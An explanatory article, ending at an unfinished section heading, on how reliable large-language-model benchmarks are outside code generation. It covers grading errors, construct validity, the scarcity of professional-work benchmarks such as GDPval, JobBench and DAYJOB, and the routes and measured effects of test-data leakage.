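# How reliable are benchmarks of large language models outside code generation?

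## What is a benchmark score made of, and where can it go wrong?

A benchmark for a large language model is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, companies quote the scores when they release a new model, and the scores influence which models people adopt. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, so a model that passes 82 of 164 tasks scores 50%.

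Each task in a benchmark is called an item. For each item, the model receives a prompt with the question and any instructions about the form of the answer. A grader then determines whether the answer passes. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, an answer key, a formula, a person or another model. Software called the harness runs the model during the test and sets its tools, time limits and number of attempts. Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same.

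*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, adds one more element, the broader ability that the score is meant to represent. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The grader checks whether the model's short answer exactly matches the reference answer, which the benchmark's creators consider correct. People then use the score to make claims about "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is much broader than solving these word problems.

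### Two items, from prompt to score

HumanEval is the classic benchmark of code generation and is now mostly of historical interest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 164 hand-written programming problems. One of them calls for a short Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions, counting from zero. The prompt contains the first line of the function, a one-sentence description and three worked examples, such as [5, 8, 7, 1] giving 12, and the model writes the rest. The harness runs the finished function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can do no damage. There it applies the item's test suite, a set of automatic checks on what the function returns, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The item counts as solved if the function passes every test,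 so nobody has to read the code and its style doesn't affect the score.

Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues were testing, solved this item on about 17% of its attempts. That makes "solved" a matter of chance on any single try, so they drew 200 answers per item and worked out the probability that at least one of k answers would pass. With n answers drawn and c of them correct, the estimate for one item is

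pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all items. If 34 of 200 answers are correct, pass@1 is 17% and pass@10 is already about 85%. Over the whole of HumanEval, Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Both figures are correct, and a reader who does not know the number of attempts can't interpret either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a stricter variant that counts an item only if every attempt succeeds. A system that succeeds 75% of the time then gets about 42% on three attempts.

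In an item from medicine, the model receives the notes from a patient's last three to five visits and has to summarise them for the doctor who is about to see the patient. A surgeon and a family physician will want different things from the record. Many summaries of different length, order and wording would be acceptable, and a summary can't be checked by running it, as code can.

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), seven physicians graded 200 summaries of this kind on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness. They rated eight of these on a five-point scale and answered yes or no on the ninth, stigmatising language. Grading one summary took about ten minutes. To turn the nine ratings into a pass or fail, someone still has to decide how to combine them, and whether a well-organised summary with one wrong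 drug in it should pass.

Other researchers have graded similar texts differently. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study in a Dutch academic hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*

 had two clinicians rate each text on three qualities: completeness, correctness and conciseness. For *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, clinicians' time was too scarce for any grading by hand, so the researchers used ROUGE, a formula that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference text. Croxford and colleagues note that such formulas agree poorly with physicians' ratings. Code has the same problem when there are no tests to run: Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often overlapped more with the reference solution than correct ones did.

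### What lies outside code generation

Code generation means writing code from a description and checking it by running it. This definition excludes much software work, including program repair, writing tests, finding vulnerabilities, code review, summarising code and drafting requirements. It also excludes exam questions, medicine, law, translation and office work.

Some tasks outside code generation can still be checked automatically. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes RepairBench, which has 574 faulty Java methods and counts how often a model's first patch passes all the tests. It notes that pass@k does not suit code comments, because the metric needs a clear right or wrong and many different comments can be valid. Medical benchmarks are also mixed. Of the 35 in *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui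 and colleagues, 2025), 22 have predefined answer choices and 13 call for free text.

SWE-bench, in which models resolve reported issues in existing software, is a borderline case of code generation. The model writes new code and the grader runs tests on it, but the model must also find its way around a large program that other people wrote. The benchmark is useful here mainly as a comparison, since it shows what can go wrong even when tests are available.

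### Leakage, weak grading and unclear prompts

Leakage, also called contamination, happens when benchmark items, their answers or close equivalents reach a model in a way that lets it answer without using the ability being tested. For instance, a model that has read a posted solution to a programming puzzle can reproduce it without working anything out. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand. They had trained Codex on public code from GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces.

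Weak grading means accepting wrong or incomplete answers (false passes) or rejecting correct ones (false fails). One false pass occurred on HumanEval's item 58, which calls for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the elements and then converts them to a Python set, which does not preserve their order. The original tests missed the mistake, but an added test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists caught it. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's test suites about eightyfold and reran 26 models. Measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the number of attempts.

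An underspecified prompt leaves out something the grader requires, so it can fairly be read in more than one way. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, in which the prompt calls for a script without naming a file path, but the tests require the script to be at a particular path. The HumanEval item about even positions has nearly the same fault. Its description does not specify whether positions are counted from zero, as programmers count them, or from one, as most other people do. Only the worked examples show that counting starts from zero, since [5, 8, 7, 1] would otherwise give 1 instead of 12.

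Some arithmetic shows how these faults enter the score. Let p be the share of items that the model answers correctly, f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts, and g the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects. Then

score = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that a model answers 60% of items correctly, and that the grader accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of every 100 items, the grader accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 3 right ones, so the score is 61%, close to the true 60% despite 7 grading errors. An unclear prompt increases the share of right answers that the grader rejects, because it rejects answers based on reasonable readings of the task. Leakage increases the share of items the model answers correctly, without changing the grader's error rates. Better grading can't remove this effect because the answers really are correct.

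### A score that repeats and a score that means something

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives about the same result. Models give different answers on different runs, and small changes to a prompt can change the score a lot. Baltes and colleagues cite work in which formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The choice of items also adds uncertainty. If HumanEval's 164 problems were a random draw from all the similar problems one could write, Codex's 28.8% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

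Human graders also disagree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Bedi and colleagues measured an average of 0.43 between clinicians who rated the same medical texts. Croxford and colleagues report 0.867 for their nine-part form. The studies used different texts and raters, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a carefully built form can make judgement much more repeatable.

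A flawed test can give the same misleading result every time, so a repeatable score also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad capture all the components of reasoning, and only those. A model might do very well on the Olympiad problems and still struggle with textbook linear algebra in another format.

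*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. Leading models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 45–69% on benchmarks built around clinical practice. Part of that gap may reflect harder items and different scoring rules, so its size does not show how much the exams overstate clinical skill. The gap is still a strong reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of clinical work.

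Scores on code benchmarks can be misleading too, even when the benchmark checks answers by running tests. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* took models that developers had tuned to do well on SWE-bench and tested them on other tasks from Django, a Python project that supplies almost half the items in a widely used subset of SWE-bench, and on a separate set of programming puzzles. Losses outnumbered gains, and no tuned model improved on all four of the other benchmarks. The SWE-bench gains were real but reflected something narrower than "coding ability".

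One way to check validity is to see which benchmarks rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" named separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Two benchmarks with the same label may disagree because they define it differently, but then their scores are not interchangeable.

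Kearns (2025) is more hopeful in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. People care whether a model can do mathematics, Kearns argues, and not how it does on any one mathematics benchmark, so many imperfect benchmarks together could give a sound estimate. This works to the extent that the benchmarks' errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove errors they share. Leakage that affects all of them shifts every score in the same direction. A common format can also produce shared errors, since Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks of the same ability.

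## Why are good benchmarks scarce outside code generation?

Averaging over many benchmarks, as Kearns suggests, only works where many exist, as they do for code generation. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 291 benchmarks released before June 2025, of which 102 (35%) test code generation. A separate review of 273 benchmarks, *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025), finds nearly the same share, 34.4%.

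Hu and colleagues divide the whole field as follows. The column adds up to more than 291 because some benchmarks cover several areas.

| Area of software work | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Coding assistance, including code generation | 124 |
| Quality management | 111 |
| Requirements and design | 25 |
| Software testing | 25 |
| Maintenance | 13 |
| Running and monitoring live systems (AIOps) | 6 |

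Within coding assistance, only 11 benchmarks test summarising code and 3 test reasoning about it. Koohestani and colleagues also found few benchmarks for vulnerability detection (about 15, or 5.4% of their benchmarks) and for code search and retrieval (about 8, or 3.0%). The exact counts depend on how the reviewers divide the tasks.

Counting benchmarks also overstates how well the smaller areas are covered, because many benchmarks have few users. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, writes in BLOG@CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* that researchers have proposed benchmarks for code review, debugging and code transformation, but none has been widely adopted.

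The gap is wider outside software. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares benchmarks with the work Americans do for a living. It covers 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for AI agents, which are systems that let a model act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. A language model matched each of 10,288 sampled tasks to the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

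The great majority of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers, and most of those tasks involved programming. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in law and in architecture and engineering, so physical work doesn't explain why these fields have so few examples.

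Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to broaden a benchmark's coverage. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks but touches only 8.7% of the work domains in the catalogue, while the 220 public tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, touch 47.8%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge one argument for the focus on programming, which is that software is useful in almost every field, so a model that programs well may speed up other work too. But a programming score does not measure whether the model can negotiate a lease or plan a budget.

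### What makes other work harder to benchmark

**There is no easy automatic check.** Once someone has written the tests for a programming problem, grading another model takes almost no effort. A sales proposal has no such tests, so somebody has to read it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had professionals compare work by models and people, and each comparison took over an hour. It collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which would take a full-time grader about a year if done one at a time. Ranking several models in one sitting saves some of that time.

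Some office work can be checked automatically. EnterpriseOps-Gym gives agents multi-step tasks in areas such as human resources and customer service, and its grader checks the final state of the databases. The best model scored 51% when Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, launched its version in July. Checking databases works when a task ends in a change to a record, such as an employee's leave balance, which is either right or wrong. A letter explaining that balance is harder to grade this way because there are many good ways to write it.

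Language models can grade the letter cheaply, but they also make errors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an automated judge that its researchers had tuned on older models badly overrated two newer ones.

**Experts are expensive.** A computer scientist can write a short programming problem without outside help, but a realistic task in nursing or accounting requires a nurse or an accountant. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, who had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. A typical task represents seven hours of professional work, so the full set of 1,320 tasks comes to more than 9,000 hours, not counting the time spent reviewing tasks and grading models.

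Chandra also conjectures that the people who build such benchmarks and the people who train models want different things. A company that sells a coding tool needs a small set of tasks close to its own product, and can accept a complicated set-up and some grading by hand. Machine-learning researchers prefer large, automatically scored sets that they can rerun as they improve a model. Small expert-made sets are therefore of little use to the researchers who could make them popular. This conjecture fits the counts.

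**Companies rarely share their software requirements with outsiders because they are confidential.** These documents set out what a program must do. Hu and colleagues report that many studies therefore still rely on old collections, such as one from 2007 with 625 requirements from 15 projects. They doubt that results on such data carry over to industry.

Medicine and finance have the same problem. Patwardhan and colleagues left out all tasks that need personal data or proprietary software, which excludes much of the daily work of hospitals and banks. About half the files in the main set of JobBench, another benchmark of professional work, come from public records, and the rest are invented. This solves the privacy problem, but invented files contain only the kinds of mess that their creators thought of.

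**Experts disagree.** When two professionals judged the same pair of GDPval deliverables, they agreed 71% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time if graders had to pick a winner. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, since the graders also considered style and layout. A benchmark can reduce the effect of disagreement by using several graders per item, which multiplies the cost, or by replacing the overall verdict with a list of specific yes-or-no criteria, which makes grading more consistent. Experts can still disagree about which criteria to include.

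**Public code repositories provide ready-made tasks.** A GitHub repository can contain a bug report, the change that fixed the bug and tests that show whether the fix works. These give a benchmark author the question, the reference answer and the grader. SWE-bench drew 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Accounting has no comparable public archive of clients' questions, working papers and proof that the answers were right. Of the benchmarks that Koohestani and colleagues reviewed, 149 took their problems from existing sources, 69 used problems written by people and 46 used problems generated by language models.

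**Researchers reuse familiar benchmarks.** Koohestani and colleagues found that other researchers rarely cite 199 of the 273 benchmarks. Many people default to a famous one such as HumanEval, which users downloaded about 82,000 times from a single site in July 2025, when recent models already scored close to 100%. Researchers have a good reason to use a familiar benchmark, because it makes their results easy to compare with earlier papers. It is therefore hard for new benchmarks to attract users, and their authors get little reward for the work.

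Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the imbalance to convenience, since benchmark authors favour tasks that are easy to state and verify. One way to test this explanation is to look at other fields where answers are easy to verify. If ease of verification matters most, those fields should have plenty of benchmarks too.

### Exam questions are plentiful

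Several benchmarks outside code generation require short answers, which a program can usually compare with a key. MATH has 12,500 competition problems, MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions in the sciences and humanities. Most of the medical benchmarks that Bedi and colleagues assembled also require short answers.

Wang and colleagues left such question sets out of their study because they counted only benchmarks in which a model acts over several steps. They note that many of the fields that look empty in their results already have good coverage of small, single-step tasks. For example, a model can be tested on thousands of legal questions without ever having to produce a contract that a client could sign. The claim that benchmarks are scarce therefore holds only for benchmarks of finished work.

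Even that shortage has eased since the two software reviews, whose coverage ends in mid-2025. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page listed tests of legal work, spreadsheet analysis, banking support and the review of medical records for insurance claims. The legal benchmark, made by the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas.

That is an average of five tasks per practice area, and GDPval's public set also has five per occupation. With five tasks, one more success raises the score by 20 percentage points. Even with the 30 tasks per occupation in the full GDPval set, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±18 points, if the tasks were a random sample of the occupation's work. These benchmarks are much better evidence about professional work in general than about a single occupation, such as pharmacist.

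### What it takes to fill the gap

Three benchmarks show how people have tried to test finished work, and how much the choice of grading affects the result.

| | GDPval | JobBench | DAYJOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 130 | 130 |
| Fields | 44 occupations | 35 occupations | Healthcare and finance |
| Grader | Professionals | LLM judge | LLM judge |
| What earns credit | Matching or beating a professional's work | Meeting every criterion in a group | Meeting every criterion in the task |
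| Recent high score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, spring 2026) | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | 24.7% and 23.9% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |

OpenAI's **GDPval** covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. In one task, the model must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, monitor and amplifier, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

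Other professionals in the same occupation graded the public tasks. They read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as the human's. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because models have recognisable habits and Grok's work occasionally included its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% when the benchmark launched in 2025. GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0% by spring 2026, according to *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

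As models approach the top of that scale, the comparison with people becomes less informative. Artificial Analysis now compares models with each other on GDPval tasks and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, against 1600 for the model that anchors the ratings. On the usual Elo formula, it should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The next two models had 1857 and 1856, so their gaps to the leader were well within the margin of error of about 26 points. These ratings have no upper limit, but they no longer show how the models compare with professionals.

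The public scores also may not carry over fully to new tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, wrote additional tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private. Five leading models scored 13 to 27 points lower on these than on the public set. Claude Fable 5, for instance, fell from 78.6% to 65.3%. The private tasks may be harder, so the drop does not prove that the models had an unfair advantage on the public ones.

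**JobBench** instead bases its tasks on the parts of their jobs that people would like to hand over. Li and colleagues used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupations. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference materials. In one resulting task, the model must compare water-quality data with official guidance over several years and find the communities at risk.

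Experts recruited online drafted JobBench's tasks, and AI tools helped expand them into full sets of files, instructions and criteria. The team then ran several agents on each task and kept it only if the agents together had met more than 90% of its criteria. This filter removes criteria that are impossible to meet because of a mistake, but it also removes sound tasks that no current agent can do, so JobBench probably understates how much difficult work remains.

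The benchmark has 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task, arranged in groups that follow a line of reasoning. The model gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure from a faulty calculation can earn nothing. An LLM judge grades a full run for about $2. Li and colleagues compared it with a more expensive judge, and the two gave total scores within 0.7 points of each other. That shows the cheaper judge is a good substitute for the other one, but not that either one's scores would match a human expert's.

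The best of 36 combinations of model and harness scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench's tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9% in one harness and 30.6% in another. GPT-5.4 reached 38.9%, less than half its GDPval score. JobBench's tasks are more demanding, with scattered and sometimes conflicting files, but the two scores also measure different things. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, which can contain mistakes, while JobBench grades the work against a list of criteria that isn't adjusted for what people usually get wrong. Neither score measures the share of a job that the model could take over.

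**DAYJOB** (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still. The researchers worked with professionals to build 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, which they estimate would take a person an average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours respectively. The requests are short, like a message from a colleague, and the model has to find what matters in about 20 files or more. GDPval's requests average 337 words and come with about one file.

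In one finance task, a model must decide whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. Someone has entered a share price given in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems and recommended delaying the reports, but missed this one.

An attempt passes only if an LLM judge finds that it meets every criterion, and a typical task has around 50. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 30 model configurations, passed 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. A model can score low under this rule even if its work is mostly correct. If it had an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, it would meet all of them only 22% of the time. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% of its healthcare attempts.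 But the looser rule treats all criteria as equally important, so it can pass work with a decisive error.

The choice of rule makes the later scores easy to misread. In November 2026, the *DAYJOB* leaderboards run by Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, listed the same model at 48.3% in healthcare and 42.5% in finance. These scores are much higher than those from two months earlier, almost certainly because the scoring rule changed, not the models. The scores of September's top five models rose by an average factor of about 2.7 in healthcare and 1.8 in finance, the same factors that Finley and colleagues report for requiring 95% of the criteria instead of all of them. On a newer set of 50 tax tasks, where Surge AI states that it uses the 95% rule, the best score is 10.8%.

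### How carefully existing benchmarks are built

More benchmarks would help only if they were sound, and their quality is mixed even in software, where checking is easiest. Koohestani and colleagues found that 218 of the 273 benchmarks they examined had outdated problems, poor documentation or no regular updates. They also found that 79 had not gone through peer review. Widely used benchmarks did not seem better maintained or more likely to have passed review.

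MBPP, a popular set of 974 basic Python problems, originally had only three simple tests per problem, and the prompt showed all three to the model. HumanEval has errors. One of its problems is to find the median of a list, and it gives 15 as the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20, when the correct answer is 8.

Such errors spread when people build on an existing benchmark. Koohestani and colleagues list 13 variants of HumanEval, which translate it into other languages, add tests or change the form of the task. Translated versions kept the original errors. Some versions with more tests took their expected outputs from the faulty reference solutions, so the added tests could enforce the same mistakes.

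Koohestani and colleagues then revised the whole benchmark, correcting errors and adding tests. Ten open models scored an average of 31.2% lower on the new version, HumanEvalNext, than on the original. The researchers had also deliberately made the problems harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much HumanEval's faults had raised scores.

Benchmarks outside code generation also suffer from carelessness. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates, which cost far less than expert graders. Expensive benchmarks can still have faults. After an average of five reviews per task, GDPval's expert graders considered only 89% of the 220 public tasks well specified, which leaves about 24 in doubt.

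## How does test material leak to a model, and how much does it raise scores?

Even a carefully built benchmark gives misleading scores if its answers have reached the model. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train language models on much of the public web, where people post benchmark items and their answers. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by what reaches the model: the item itself, the document behind it, the later outcome, the general pattern of the items, or an answer that the model finds during the test. They put the routes in this order because the usual remedy for each fails against the next.

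Not everything a model has read before a test counts as leakage. A model that has read a pharmacology textbook can fairly use it in a test of medical knowledge, but a model that has read a solved case has an unfair advantage if that case appears in a test of diagnosing unfamiliar patients.

### Five routes to the answer

The most familiar kind of leak is a test item appearing in the training data. For example, a website for medical students might post an exam question with its answer, and a developer's web crawler might copy the page into the training data. The model can then recall the answer without working out the diagnosis. A reworded or translated copy can also help the model, and a search of the training data for matching strings of words may miss it. Benchmark creators can prevent this kind of leak by keeping the items private, as a held-out set.

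A held-out set doesn't help if the answer was public before anyone wrote the question. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private benchmark in clinical genetics with questions based on published case reports. An item might list a child's symptoms and require the name of the faulty gene. A model that has never seen the item may still have read the case report, which names the gene. This problem is especially likely in expert fields such as medicine and law, because benchmark authors usually need a documented answer to grade against. To reduce this risk, they can check where their source material comes from, or write questions that require facts from several documents.

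When the answer to a question depends on a later event, checking the source material for the answer is not enough to rule out a leak. Suppose a benchmark gives a model the opinion polls from the month before a past election and asks it to forecast the winner. The polls don't contain the result. But if the model's developers collected its training data after the election, the model has probably read the result in many news articles and doesn't need to forecast anything. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by using only questions that were still open when the model's training data ended.

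A new question can still follow an old pattern. An arithmetic problem written today with new names and numbers may have no copy in any training data, but if the data contains thousands of problems with the same structure, the model may go through the usual steps without working out whether they apply. Angulo and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which models did well on new word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant detail. For example, a problem about the price of ten pencils might mention that three are blue, and a model might wrongly subtract three. Today's models are much better at mathematics, but the test is still useful. Benchmark developers can prepare altered questions that require the same ability and report scores on both the original and altered versions.

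Whether familiarity with a pattern should count as leakage is debatable. People also learn by practising typical problems, which is not usually considered cheating. As with GSM8K, the answer depends on whether the score is meant to measure skill at school word problems or reasoning in general. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that this route is hard to separate from poor construct validity.

None of these precautions helps if the model can look up the answer during the test. An agent with web search, for example, may open a page that contains both the question and its answer. This run-time leakage depends on the harness as well as the benchmark, because the harness determines whether the model can search the web. Benchmark designers can't rule it out in advance, so whoever runs the test has to restrict what the model can reach and check what it opened.

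Published reports rarely make clear which of these routes were open. Angulo and colleagues had two outside raters examine benchmark papers, independent evaluations and system cards (developers' reports on their own models). Of 38 documents, 5% fully described their precautions against leaked items, another 16% or so mentioned the problem without enough detail, and none dealt with all five routes. These percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For run-time leakage, they agreed on only 55% of the documents in the main comparison, partly because it was often unclear whether the model could look things up.

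### What happens when researchers leak the answers on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of leakage by training a model on a benchmark's items and comparing its scores before and after. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports this experiment on five benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven models gained from "intensive contamination", meaning heavy exposure to leaked material.

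| Benchmark | Content | Smallest gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.2 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 4.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 3.3 | 18.7 | 54.7 |
| RepliQA | Questions about invented documents | 1.9 | 33.3 | 78.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 18.6 | 35.3 | 53.5 |

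The same intensive training on test answers could add 2 points or almost 80. Part of the variation comes from how much room a model has to improve, since one that already answers 90% of the items correctly can gain at most 10 points. But lack of room can't explain the small gains on RepliQA, which asks about invented documents whose facts a model is unlikely to know beforehand. One model gained 78.7 points on these questions and another only 1.9, so even intensive training on the answers does not guarantee that a model learns them.

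The training also caused models to get some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. On GSM8K, five models kept between 88% and 96% of their correct answers. The net gain in score therefore slightly understates how many questions a model newly answered correctly.

These experiments show how much leakage can raise scores under conditions that favour a large effect. In ordinary training, a leaked item may appear once among trillions of words, so a typical accidental leak probably raises scores much less.

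Angulo and colleagues cite three other experiments that varied what the models were exposed to. In 2023, Yang and others trained a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on reworded benchmark items, and its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. This shows that leaked items can raise scores even when they are reworded. Kocyigit and others (2025), who studied machine translation, found that the size of the effect depends on the model's scale, so the same leaked text can help one model more than another. Spiesberger and others (2026) found that training on items with a similar structure can raise scores even without a copy of the test. That supports treating the general pattern as a separate route, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement is real learning.

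### How much leaks by accident

To find accidental leakage directly, researchers need to see the training data, which most developers keep secret. The training data for StarCoder, a family of code models from 2023, is public. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched it for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++.

They first used a program to find pairs of similar texts. The program broke each text into two-token sequences, where a token is a word or symbol, and measured the overlap between the resulting sets A and B as

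J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of sequences that both texts contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. It flagged pairs with an overlap above 0.7. Comparing every item with every file would have meant 1.7 trillion comparisons, so the program used a faster approximation to pick out likely matches. Two experienced programmers then reviewed each flagged pair, and a third settled their disagreements. Fewer than a third of the flagged pairs turned out to be real duplicates.

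On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. Two benchmarks account for much of the difference between languages. All 40 of the short faulty programs in QuixBugs had leaked because the training data included a copy of the whole benchmark. Without QuixBugs, the Python average falls to about 2%. In Java, 55.7% of BigCloneBench had leaked, nearly all of it through a single software project. Without BigCloneBench, the Java average falls to about 0.7%, the same as for C/C++.

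The results also differ by task:

| Task | Benchmarks | Average share of leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicated code | 1 | 55.7% |
| Program repair | 9 | 12.5%, or 1.5% without QuixBugs |
| Resolving reported issues | 2 | 9.7% |
| Writing log statements | 2 | 3.1% |
| Code generation | 33 | 0.3% |
| Vulnerability detection | 3 | 0.1% |
| Code review | 6 | Less than 0.1% |

The figure for code generation differs from the one Zhou and colleagues published because theirs contains an error. They list a leak rate of 10.8% for APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, but the 108 leaked problems they found are 1.08% of the total. This error makes their published average for code generation, 0.62%, about twice as high as it should be.

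Leakage rates were high mostly in benchmarks whose material was already public. Issue-resolution benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their items from GitHub, and many APPS problems match answers that people posted after practising on the puzzle site LeetCode. But 26 of the 33 code generation benchmarks had no detected leakage. Code generation thus had less leakage than several other kinds of software work, though the differences are based on a few benchmarks and a single set of training data.

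These rates are also a lower limit on the leakage of the items themselves, because a search for similar text can miss translations and thorough rewordings. The search does not cover the documents, outcomes or patterns that Angulo and colleagues describe. It also does not show how often exam questions leak, because StarCoder was trained mainly on code. Medical exam questions may well have higher rates, since they circulate on revision sites and forums.

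Zhou and colleagues tested StarCoder on leaked and other problems from APPS. The largest version they tried, with 7 billion parameters, solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on a single attempt and 0.9% of the others. The leaked problems may also have been easier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. People post solutions to beginners' puzzles more often than to hard competition problems, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe adjusting for difficulty. They also had at most 108 leaked problems to test, so the 4.4% reflects only a handful of successes. Even if leakage caused the whole difference, it would have raised the model's total score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

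In a more recent accident, science test questions ended up in the training data of Soofi S, an open language model that a German consortium released in July 2026. The consortium disclosed the data, and according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), outside users then found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, in both English and machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, the subset whose scores developers most often quote.

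The consortium had meant to include only practice questions from 25 benchmarks, to familiarise the model with common test formats. Its software selected questions labelled "train". GPQA has no separate practice set, and its test questions have that label by default on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. A full check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

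The developers of Soofi S had tracked its scores during training without noticing anything wrong. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but the rise was steady and similar to its progress on other tests. At launch, the consortium had reported a GPQA Diamond score 9.6 points above Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The whole gap can't be attributed to the leak, because Soofi S was also trained on a different mix of texts, with much more German. Separating the two causes would require training the model again without the leaked questions.

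The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models in its comparison, but their order did not change. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the training data was open, so the same mistake could easily go unnoticed if a developer keeps its data secret.

### What a model remembers

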